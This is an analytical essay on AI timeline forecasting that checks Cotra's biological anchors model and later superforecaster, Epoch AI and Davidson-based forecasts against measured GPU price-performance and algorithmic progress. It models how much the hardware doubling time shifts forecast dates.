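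Two cells are blank for lack of a reliable price, but the formulas still give break-even prices for them. An A100 bought in 2020 for less than about $24,600 would already have beaten Cotra's 2025 level, and a B200 beats it at any rent below $6.75 an hour.

Buying looks cheaper because the purchase price covers only the chip. Spread over three years, $34,000 comes to $1.29 an hour, about half the H100's example rent. The rest of the rent covers the server, network, building, staff, idle hours, and the provider's profit. Electricity is a small part of the rest because it costs far less than the chip.

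Cotra worked from a rental price, so the forecast of 4 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar is best compared with rental prices, and by that measure it was within about 20%. But the model is about the largest training runs, and the companies that do them either own their chips or rent them in bulk. Their costs are closer to the purchase price plus the cost of servers and buildings. Even if servers and buildings doubled the cost of a B200, a dollar would buy about 9 × 10^17 FLOP, more than twice the forecast.

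### A correction worth eight years

Cotra came to a similar conclusion before most of this hardware existed. In *Two year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022), she wrote that her starting level for 2020 had been nearly ten times too low. Hadshar lists her three reasons:

- The estimate used the V100, but the A100 was two to three times as powerful.
- It used the public rental price, but big companies paid two to three times less.
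- It assumed that training used a third of a chip's peak speed, but utilisation had since risen to about half.

Cotra multiplied 2.5, 2.5 and 1.5 to get 9.4, which raises the forecast for 2025 from 4 × 10^17 to 3.8 × 10^18. She left the doubling time at 2.5 years.

A factor of 9.4 is 3.2 doublings, or about eight years of progress at that rate. If Cotra had kept the old starting level and shortened the doubling time to two years, the forecast would have taken 32 years to get 9.4 times ahead of the original. An error of this size in the starting level therefore matters more than a plausible error in the rate for any forecast that ends within a few decades.

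The first reason is that the V100, a 2017 chip, was treated as the state of the art in 2020. Three years of progress at Cotra's own rate is a factor of 2.3, which accounts for almost all of the 2.5-fold gap to the A100.

The bulk discount made sense for the V100 but makes less sense for later chips. Over three years, a V100 cost $0.44 an hour to own and $1 to rent, so a large customer could plausibly pay less than half the public price. An H100 costs $1.29 an hour to own over the same period. A 2.5-fold discount on a rent of $2.50 would bring the rent down to $1, which is less than the cost of the chip itself. Owners can still make a profit if they keep chips for longer than three years.

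The table scores both versions of the forecast for 2025, in doublings above or below it.

| Hardware and assumptions | FLOP per dollar | Against 4 × 10^17 | Against 3.8 × 10^18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 rented at $2.50, one-third utilisation | 4.7 × 10^17 | 0.2 above | 3.0 below |
| B200 bought, one-third utilisation | 1.8 × 10^18 | 2.2 above | 1.1 below |
| B200 bought, half utilisation | 2.7 × 10^18 | 2.7 above | 0.5 below |

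The first row is not a fair test of the revised forecast, which assumed a bulk price and better utilisation. The last row is closer to Cotra's 2022 assumptions. On that row, the revised figure is about 40% too high, before counting the cost of servers and buildings. The original was too low by a factor of almost seven. The correction went in the right direction but probably a little too far, at least at 16-bit precision.

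### The superforecasters' price

The superforecasters' median of 7 × 10^17 FLOP per dollar for the end of 2024 comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Each forecaster also gave 5th and 95th percentile estimates, and Hadshar combines the medians of these into a 90% range.

Actual price-performance exceeded that range early. Epoch AI estimates that the best GPU price-performance had already reached 4.2 × 10^18 in 2023, six times the median forecast for 2024. Hadshar finds the forecasters' miss striking because they made their forecasts later than Cotra did and for an earlier date.

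The two numbers seem to measure the same kind of price. The tournament question was about the lowest price of computation on a widely used processor, based on its retail price at release, and Epoch AI's estimate is for the GPU with the highest price-performance. Neither number is for a typical data-centre chip. Over three years, an H100 running at peak speed would give only 2.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar. A $270 gaming card from 2023 with 21.4 TFLOP/s would give 2.5 × 10^18 at one-third utilisation and 7.5 × 10^18 at peak speed, so 4.2 × 10^18 is plausible for a good gaming card.

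The two figures may convert speed to total FLOP differently. If one was based on peak speed and the other on one-third utilisation, the conversion would account for a factor of three, and the superforecasters would still have been too pessimistic, but by one doubling instead of 2.6.

Cotra's forecast of 3.8 × 10^18 is based on a different price, the one a large company pays. Hadshar thinks this difference explains most of the 5.4-fold gap between Cotra's forecast and the superforecasters'. A 2.5-fold discount explains a little over half of the gap on a logarithmic scale.

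Some forecasters used faulty data, which was probably the main cause of the miss, but they also had reasons to expect slow progress. One team cited the *More Moore* chapter of the IRDS as evidence that prices had been falling more slowly since 2010. Others mentioned a possible war over Taiwan, physical limits and the rarity of some chip materials. More optimistic forecasters argued that the pandemic had temporarily inflated prices and that the older, faster trend might return.

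An error in the 2024 price also distorts the superforecasters' halving time of 4.1 years, because Hadshar calculated it from their prices for 2024 and 2050. Their 2050 price implies about 6 × 10^19 FLOP per dollar. Starting from 4.2 × 10^18 in 2023, price-performance would need to double only every seven years to reach that level by 2050. At Cotra's rate, it would reach it in about 2033. Either the superforecasters expected an extreme slowdown or, more likely, their 2050 price was too high for the same reason as their 2024 price.

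### How fast prices really fell

Some readers thought Cotra's 2.5-year figure was too optimistic. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines*, for example, predicted slower hardware progress over the next 50 years.

The first good check came in 2022, when Epoch AI fitted a trend to 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021 and found that speed per dollar at 32-bit precision had doubled every 2.46 years. Cotra had estimated that it doubled every three to four years from 2008 to 2018, and earlier studies of GPUs had found doubling times from 1.5 to 4.4 years. Epoch AI attributed the spread partly to small datasets, since one of the fastest estimates, 1.8 years, used nine data points.

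Later studies used different chips and precisions. The table converts their yearly rates into doubling times.

| Measure of price-performance | Doubling time (years) |
|---|---|
| Epoch AI: 470 GPUs, 32-bit, 2006–2021 | 2.5 (95% interval 2.2–2.7) |
| Epoch AI: 91 GPUs, 16-bit | 2.3 (1.7–3.6) |
| Epoch AI: 26 GPUs used in machine learning, 32-bit | 2.1 (1.5–3.1) |
| Epoch AI: best GPU each month, 32-bit | 3.0 (2.5–3.5) |
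| Later Epoch AI trend, 16-bit | 2.6 |
| Zheng and colleagues: data-centre GPUs, 16-bit | 1.9 |
| Del Sozzo and colleagues: Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 16-bit, 2007–2025 | 2.0 |
| Epoch AI: AI chips sold since 2023, after inflation | 1.7 |
| V100 to B200, bought, 16-bit | 3.0 |
| **Cotra's assumption** | **2.5** |
| **Tournament superforecasters, 2024–2050** | **4.1** |

Every estimate falls between 1.7 and three years, so Cotra's assumption is well inside the range. The superforecasters' assumption and the critic's figure of 50 years are outside it, although most of the years they cover are still to come.

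Nearly all of the data behind the 2022 trend predates Cotra's forecast, so the trend confirms her reading of the past but is a weaker test of her forecast than it looks. The estimate for the period since 2023 is better evidence, and it suggests somewhat faster progress than she assumed. That pace may not last, because much of the period was a boom in which the mix of chips on sale changed quickly.

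Del Sozzo and colleagues explain why their rate of 41% a year is higher than Epoch AI's later figure of 30%. Epoch AI covered about 170 devices, many of them rarely used for AI, and fitted separate trends for ordinary circuits and Tensor Cores. Del Sozzo and colleagues covered only Nvidia's data-centre chips and used whichever circuits were faster, arguing that both kinds compete for space on the chip, so a designer can shrink one to make room for the other. They did not adjust prices for inflation, which makes their rate a few points lower than it would be in constant dollars.

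Pooling the circuits is sensible for measuring what AI companies gained, but its drawback for forecasting is that the trend includes the roughly tenfold jump from 16-bit hardware and Tensor Cores, which designers can't repeat. Taking a factor of ten out of 18 years of growth at 41% leaves about 24% a year, or a doubling every 3.2 years. This crude adjustment agrees with the comparison between the V100 and the B200, which both have Tensor Cores. A forecaster who expects no new jump of this kind should use a doubling time nearer three years than two.

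Memory has improved far more slowly. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that memory capacity per dollar grew by 9.0% a year and memory bandwidth per dollar by 7.8%, doubling every eight or nine years. Workloads that spend most of their time waiting for data have become cheaper at closer to that rate. This is one reason to look beyond FLOP/s when comparing chips for running models. The Inference Performance Index, a November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, also counts memory and communication between chips.

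In the comparison that Astral Codex Ten describes, Cotra's biological anchors model came close on both FLOP per dollar and willingness to spend. Its main error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year, while the later estimate was 200%.

### Scores at 8 and 4 bits

Shorter number formats would make all of these results look better for the hardware and worse for the 2020 forecast. The table doubles a B200's speed each time the number of bits is halved, and assumes that the chip cost $40,000 and runs at one-third of its peak. The last column compares the B200 with a V100 at 16 bits, the shortest format the V100's Tensor Cores handled.

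| Precision on the B200 | FLOP per dollar | Against 4 × 10^17 | Against 3.8 × 10^18 | Doubling time since the V100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | 1.8 × 10^18 | 4.4× | 0.5× | 3.0 years |
| 8-bit | 3.6 × 10^18 | 8.9× | 0.9× | 2.1 years |
| 4-bit | 7.1 × 10^18 | 18× | 1.9× | 1.6 years |

Cotra's revised forecast for 2025 is almost exactly right if performance is measured at 8-bit precision. That measure is fair because she listed the move from 16 to 8 bits among the improvements she expected. Measuring at 4 bits is harder to defend, since she never counted on that format and a training run may not be able to do all its arithmetic at that precision.

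Nvidia sped up Blackwell Ultra's B300 mainly at 4 bits, which widens the gap between formats. If it cost the same $40,000, a dollar would buy 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP at 4 bits but still only 3.6 × 10^18 at 8 bits, because its 8-bit speed is the same as the B200's. Whether price-performance had improved would therefore depend on the format used to measure it.

Del Sozzo and colleagues' argument against mixing precisions is stronger for forecasts than for history. A company that moved its training from 16 to 8 bits got twice as much arithmetic for its money, provided its models were just as good. But it got that gain only once, and a trend line drawn through the change will keep adding it every few years. It is safest to forecast at a fixed precision and include any expected change of format as a separate, one-off factor.

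### A model in which GPUs stop improving

In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn and Tamay Besiroglu tried to work out when the trend would end. Their model, in Epoch AI's *Predicting GPU Performance*, uses 1,948 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021. They started with 21 features of each chip and found that just two, the number of cores and the process size, accounted for 95% of the variation in speed. A core here is one of a GPU's many small arithmetic units, and process size is the length in the node's name. The fitted equation is

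log10(FLOP/s) = 10.07 + 0.92 × log10(cores) − 0.40 × log10(process size in nm)

Over the period studied, the number of cores doubled every 2.7 years and process size halved every 4.8 years. Under the equation, these trends make speed double every 2.4 years, with about 80% of the growth coming from the extra cores.

The model then adds two limits. First, process size stops falling somewhere between 3 nm, where electrons would tunnel through the transistor too easily, and about 0.7 nm, which is not much more than the width of a silicon atom. After that, designers can add cores only by using fewer transistors in each, down to a second limit based mainly on past GPUs, which have used at least 600,000 transistors per core. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu ran the model 1,000 times with different limits and growth rates. In the median run, process size stopped falling in 2030 and all progress ended in 2033.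 They predicted that GPU speed would level off between 2027 and 2035, at 10^14 to 10^15 FLOP/s.

That ceiling is for 32-bit arithmetic without Tensor Cores, so it is a poor guide to the speeds AI companies care about. The B200 already reaches 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP/s at 16 bits, but this doesn't mean the prediction failed. The price-performance figure given with the ceiling, 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP per dollar, appears to be one GPU's lifetime output, not divided by its price, since three years at 10^14 FLOP/s comes to 9.5 × 10^21 FLOP. For a $1,000 card, the ceiling would be about 10^19 to 10^20 FLOP per dollar.

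It is too early to judge the end date, but parts of the model can be tested. For 16,384 cores at "5 nm", roughly the specification of Nvidia's 2022 RTX 4090 gaming card, the equation gives 46 TFLOP/s, but the card reaches 82.6 TFLOP/s. Clock speed accounts for the whole difference, since 46 TFLOP/s from that many cores implies 1.4 GHz and the card runs at 2.52 GHz. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu left clock speed out because it had risen so little.

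Growth since then has been slower than in the model, where the fastest GPUs doubled in speed every 2.7 years until they reached the limits. The RTX 4090's successor, the RTX 5090 of early 2025, has 21,760 cores and reaches about 105 TFLOP/s. That is a gain of 27% in a little over two years, compared with nearly 80% on the model's trend. Nvidia made both cards on much the same manufacturing process, so this single generation may exaggerate the slowdown. AI chips sped up far more over the same period because Nvidia focused on Tensor Cores and on joining two dies in one package.

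Epoch AI argued, citing Pollack's rule, that a tenfold increase in chip size would make a GPU only about three times as fast. This assumption is weak because the rule is about making a single core more complex, while a GPU gets bigger by adding cores that work in parallel. On a suitable workload, twice as many cores do twice as much arithmetic. The argument that bigger chips do little for speed per dollar is sounder, since buyers have to pay for the extra silicon.

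The most serious objection is to using node names as transistor sizes. Hobbhahn and Besiroglu acknowledged that process size is a made-up quantity, but defended using it by showing that it had closely tracked the smallest real dimension of a transistor. That may have been good enough for fitting past data, but it doesn't work for a physical limit. The limits of 0.7 to 3 nm refer to real lengths, such as the gate or the fin, and the model compares them with a label. Today's "2 nm" chips still have gates about 14 nm long. Going by the label, shrinking is nearly over, but gates are still about 20 times longer than the 0.7 nm limit. The IRDS, however, expects them to stop shrinking at 12 nm.

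Node labels can also fall below the physical limit on transistor size. Imec's roadmap has a "0.3 nm" node in 2038, which is narrower than a silicon atom. The predicted end date therefore depends on how companies name their processes. Transistors per square millimetre would be a better input, because engineers can measure it and it captures gains from stacking, which the model leaves out.

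## How much do AI timelines depend on the hardware doubling time?

The hardware doubling time matters little if AI budgets keep growing and algorithms keep improving at their recent rates. In that case, lengthening it from Cotra's 2.5 years to the superforecasters' 4.1 years moves a typical forecast about four months later. If spending and algorithms instead progress at the slower rates Cotra assumed, the same change moves the forecast about three years later.

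### The waiting time as a formula

In a compute-based model, transformative AI becomes affordable when the effective compute of the largest training run catches up with the amount required. Let G be the gap between them today, counted in doublings. If hardware price-performance, spending and algorithmic efficiency double every T, S and A years, the largest run grows by

R = 1/T + 1/S + 1/A

doublings a year, and the wait in years is

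t = G / R

A small increase in T lowers R by 1/T² times that increase, and each unit of R lost adds about G/R² years to the wait. Multiplying the two gives the sensitivity to the hardware doubling time:

dt/dT = G / (R²T²)

Faster growth in spending or faster algorithmic progress raises the total growth rate, R, but doesn't change the hardware doubling time, T, so the sensitivity of the wait to T falls with the square of R. Making T 1% longer lengthens the wait by 1% times hardware's share of R.

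For example, closing a gap of seven orders of magnitude takes 7 × log2(10) = 23.3 doublings. The table shows how many years that would take at different hardware doubling times.

| Spending and algorithms | Hardware: 2.5 years | Hardware: 4.1 years | Hardware stops improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both double every 2.5 years | 19.4 | 22.3 | 29.1 |
| Spending grows 2.5× a year, algorithms 3× | 7.0 | 7.4 | 8.0 |

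At a doubling time T of 2.5 years, a small increase in T lengthens the wait at a rate of 2.6 years per year of T in the upper row and 0.34 in the lower row. Hardware provides a third of the growth in the upper row but only 12% in the lower row, where even a complete halt in hardware progress would add just one year to the wait.

Errors in the starting level likewise have a smaller effect on the date when spending and algorithms also help to close the gap. Cotra's 9.4-fold correction of 2022 equals eight years of hardware progress, but it moves the date by 2.7 years in the upper row and one year in the lower.

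### The tournament's numbers in Cotra's model

Hadshar put the superforecasters' answers from the 2022 tournament into Cotra's model and kept Cotra's distribution for the computation required to train transformative AI. The table shows the probability that enough computation will be affordable by each date.

| Inputs | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
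| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | About 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | About 2065 |
| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | After 2100 |

Hadshar names the growth of spending as the largest source of the difference and the hardware halving time as the other main one, but gives no numerical split. The formula can supply a rough one. The superforecasters expected spending on the largest training run to double every 8.4 years, compared with Cotra's 2.5. With the same gap of seven orders of magnitude and algorithms doubling every 2.5 years, the waits are:

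| | Spending doubles in 2.5 years | Spending doubles in 8.4 years |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware doubles in 2.5 years | 19.4 | 25.3 |
| Hardware doubles in 4.1 years | 22.3 | 30.5 |

Slower hardware adds 2.9 years if spending grows quickly and 5.2 years if it grows slowly. The average of these two figures is about 36% of the 11-year delay, and slower spending growth accounts for the other 64%.

The forecasts also started from different spending levels. The superforecasters expected the largest training run of 2024 to cost $35 million, while Cotra expected $1 billion in 2025, which is 4.8 doublings more. When starting levels are included, hardware accounts for between a fifth and a third of the gap between the two forecasts, depending on whether the comparison uses Cotra's original hardware level or the revised one. The superforecasters' starting budget was too low, since Epoch AI estimated that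 the largest run of 2023 cost about $61 million.

The superforecasters were more optimistic than Cotra about algorithmic progress. They expected the computation needed for a fixed result to halve every 1.6 years, though their question concerned image classification, where progress is probably easier than on general abilities. Hadshar also tried a longer halving time of 2.7 years, and the model's output barely changed. Under the simple formula, the effect would be large, so something else in the model must be limiting algorithmic progress. Cotra did expect less room for improvement under the comparisons that already require little computation.

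With the superforecasters' inputs, the model puts the chance of transformative AI by 2070 at about 35%. When the organisers asked them directly, their median answer was 3.75%, so they would presumably reject much of the model, not just its hardware prices.

### The 2025 update of Davidson's model

Davidson's model originally predicted that AI would automate the whole economy by about 2040. In 2025 John Crox changed the model's growth rates and its estimate of how much work AI could already do.

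| Version | Full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | About 2040 |
| New growth rates only | Late 2034 |
| New estimate of present automation only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The new growth rates came from Epoch AI's data. Physical compute in the largest training runs was growing four- to fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, so effective compute was growing about 12-fold a year. The original settings had implied growth of about 2.5-fold a year.

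Crox assumed that the AI systems of late 2024 could do 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. In Davidson's model, AI that can do every task needs about six orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI that can do 1% of them. Crox estimated that the best systems of 2024 had used about 10^27 effective FLOP, which put full automation at 2 × 10^32 instead of Davidson's 10^36.

Simple division gives dates close to the model's. At 12-fold growth a year, getting from 10^27 to 10^36 takes 8.3 years and getting to 2 × 10^32 takes 4.9, so full automation would arrive in about 2033 or 2029. The smaller gap therefore accounts for more of the update than faster growth does, but it depends on the 2.5% figure, which is the update's least well-supported number. Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% plausible and admitted that the figure was hard to ground in data. His scenarios, which vary this and other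 inputs, give dates from 2026 to the mid-2030s.

The hardware doubling time has little effect on Crox's forecast date for full automation. Crox used growth in price-performance of about 35% a year, which is 12% of the total growth on a logarithmic scale. Substituting the superforecasters' doubling time of 4.1 years would delay full automation by about three months.

### Reconciling it with the 2026 retrospective

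Scott Alexander used Crox's work in a 2026 retrospective on Cotra's model, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten. He attributed the model's late dates to its underestimate of algorithmic progress rather than to its assumptions about hardware or spending. Cotra had relied mainly on a study of image classifiers, which found that the computation needed to match a 2012 system halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark. Alexander notes that later research found much faster progress on hard tasks than on easy ones, so her adjustment went in the wrong direction. Even without the adjustment, a 16-month halving time implies that efficiency grows by only 68% a year, far below the actual 200%.

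The formula supports his emphasis on algorithms. With all three doubling times at 2.5 years, the wait is 19.4 years. Tripling algorithmic efficiency every year cuts it to just under 10 years, while raising hardware growth to 49% a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2023, cuts it only to 17.

Some of Alexander's figures do not match Crox's. Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 with Epoch AI's numbers, but the growth rates alone give late 2034. Getting 2030 also requires the new estimate of current automation.

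Alexander puts actual growth in effective compute at 10.7-fold a year, and Crox puts it at about 12-fold. Both use a factor of three for algorithms. Alexander calculated the other factor, 3.6 for physical computation, by multiplying separate estimates of spending, prices and the length of training runs, whereas Crox started from the growth in the runs themselves.

Alexander and Crox differ more on the growth that the forecasters had expected. Alexander gives 3.6-fold a year for both Cotra and Davidson, while Crox gives 2.5-fold for Davidson. In Davidson's settings, physical computation grows about 1.9-fold a year before any gain in chip efficiency, and algorithms improve about 1.24-fold. Together these make 2.4-fold, which supports Crox's figure. Alexander's figure fits Cotra's forecast for the years up to 2025. In that forecast, budgets rise from $20 million to $1 billion in five years,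 or 2.2-fold a year, and multiplying by 1.3 for hardware and 1.3 for algorithms gives about 3.7. Alexander's figure could also be a slip, because he gives 3.6 for the actual growth in physical computation too.

Algorithms explain about three-quarters of the shortfall if the expected increase was 3.6-fold, and a little over half if it was 2.5-fold. In the second case, spending explains most of the rest. Hardware prices explain little of the shortfall in either case.

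### Objections to the fixed inputs

The blogger nostalgebraist argued that the results of Cotra's model depend mainly on the assumption that Moore's law will continue. The model gives a 34% chance of affordable transformative AI by 2100 if hardware stops improving, 78% under Cotra's hardware forecast, and 88% if computation is free.

Alexander replies that the model has many background assumptions but is still useful for turning them into a date. He also thinks that AI is on course to arrive before Moore's law fails. Another reply is that Cotra's ceiling is nearly seven orders of magnitude above no progress, so each order of magnitude adds only about six percentage points. A tenfold gain from algorithms or spending would add about as much. The objection is strong against the model's probabilities for 2100 but weak against those for the 2030s, because hardware will have had less time to improve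 by then. nostalgebraist was also right that a complicated model could depend on one or two thinly researched numbers, and mentioned the algorithmic forecast almost as an aside.

Matthew Barnett's *A comment on Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines* objects that Cotra's final probabilities leave out uncertainty about hardware, spending and algorithms. Her distribution for the required computation runs from about 10^24 to 10^50 FLOP, but the other three each follow a single path. Barnett also thought there was about an 80% chance that the hardware milestones were too optimistic, and concluded that the distribution for AI timelines should be both wider and later.

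A commenter noted that widening a distribution also makes very early dates more likely. Barnett's point about single values has held up better than his hardware forecast, since price-performance has recently doubled faster than every 2.5 years. But algorithmic progress was the input that most needed a distribution. In the slow example, varying the hardware doubling time from 1.5 to 4.1 years gives a wait of 16 to 22 years, while varying algorithmic progress from tripling every year to doubling every 3.5 years gives a wait of 10 to 21 years.

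Marius Hobbhahn, who co-wrote the model in which GPUs stop improving, also said that using single values contributes to overconfidence. In *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines*, he reran Cotra's model with his own inputs.

| Inputs | Hardware doubling time (years) | Algorithmic doubling time (years) | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra, 2020 | 2.5 | 2–3.5 | 2052 |
| Hobbhahn, personal view | 3 | 1.3–1.6 | 2041 |
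| Hobbhahn, best guess for the model | 2.8 | 1.3–1.6 | 2036 |
| Hobbhahn, aggressive | 2.5 | 1–1.3 | 2032 |

His best guess was 16 years earlier than Cotra's, even though he assumed that hardware would improve more slowly. He also assumed faster algorithms and a transformative model that would need about 30 times less computation relative to the brain, and he gave less weight to the comparison with evolution. In December 2023 he withdrew the slower hardware rate, because it was based on the speed of 32-bit arithmetic, which AI training no longer uses, and moved his median to 2030 or earlier.

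Epoch AI's 2023 Direct Approach model drew its growth rates from distributions, as these critics had asked. It gave a median date of 2029, with a 10% chance that AI would arrive by 2025 and a 10% chance that it would not arrive before 2084. The long tail probably comes from the model's limits on spending and algorithmic progress, because a simulation that reaches those limits before AI arrives can grow only slowly afterward.

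Holden Karnofsky, who led the foundation where Cotra worked, offered a more modest defence of her model in *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*. He valued it for ruling out extreme dates. Its late bound held up better than its early one. According to Alexander, the model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as the median view in early 2026.

### Evidence from late 2026

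Newer evidence points to an even larger role for algorithms. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), writes that algorithmic progress accounts for most of the recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier.

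That is a small budget by the standards of the timeline models. At the 1.8 × 10^18 FLOP per dollar that buying a B200 provides, 10^26 operations cost about $56 million in chips, compared with Cotra's $1 billion. Kaplan adds that public estimates of the computation behind Claude models have typically been too high. If the same is true of other companies' models, Crox's figure of fourfold growth in physical computation is too high and his figure of threefold growth in algorithmic efficiency is probably too low.

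Algorithmic progress may also be speeding up. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR, an independent evaluator, had access to internal data, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. If algorithmic efficiency grew at twice its earlier rate, or ninefold a year, the wait in the fast example would fall from 7.0 to 4.8 years, and slower hardware would add only two months.

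These calculations treat hardware and algorithms as independent, which they are not. Researchers need computation to test their ideas, and Kaplan calls it perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research computation)^0.45

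METR attributed about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues the share falls below half if the company expanded its research computation in step with its researchers' productivity. The argument uses an equation with assumed exponents, though Tadepalli says the conclusion does not depend on that equation.

In this model, cheaper chips allow both larger training runs and more experiments, which improve algorithms. Suppose that research budgets and labour follow the same path whatever chips cost. If hardware price-performance doubles every 4.1 years instead of every 2.5, then after five years researchers have 42% less computation and algorithms improve 22% more slowly. In the fast example, this delays AI by about 13 months instead of the four months given by the simple formula, so AI arrives after 8.1 years instead of 7.4. Hardware therefore matters about three times as much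 as the simple formula implies, though still less than in Cotra's original model.

### When hardware would dominate again

Fast growth in spending cannot last long. Crox thought that budgets could keep growing at their present pace only until around 2030, when each leading company would have to spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres. Algorithmic progress could slow too, if the easier improvements run out or if companies stop expanding their research.

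The table starts with the fast example and changes the growth rates after three years. It uses the simple formula, which leaves out the effect of hardware on research.

| After three years | Wait if hardware doubles in 2.5 years | Wait if it doubles in 4.1 years | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 7.0 | 7.4 | 0.3 |
| Spending stops growing | 9.7 | 10.5 | 0.8 |
| Spending stops growing, and algorithms double only every 2.5 years | 19.7 | 24.4 | 4.8 |
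| Spending and algorithms both stop | 36.3 | 59.6 | 23.3 |

If only spending is limited, AI timelines still don't depend mainly on hardware, because algorithmic efficiency that triples every year provides most of the growth needed. Hardware becomes the largest source of growth only if algorithmic progress slows until its doubling time is longer than hardware's.

If AI needs as much computation as evolution used, timelines still depend heavily on the price of chips in the 2040s, because spending would have to level off long before the gap closed. At constant growth rates, doubling the gap to 14 orders of magnitude only doubles the delay from slower hardware, to eight months. But closing that gap would take 14 years, and spending that grows 2.5-fold a year would rise by a factor of about 370,000 in that time. A training run that cost $1 billion at the start would cost more than the world produces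 in a year by the end.
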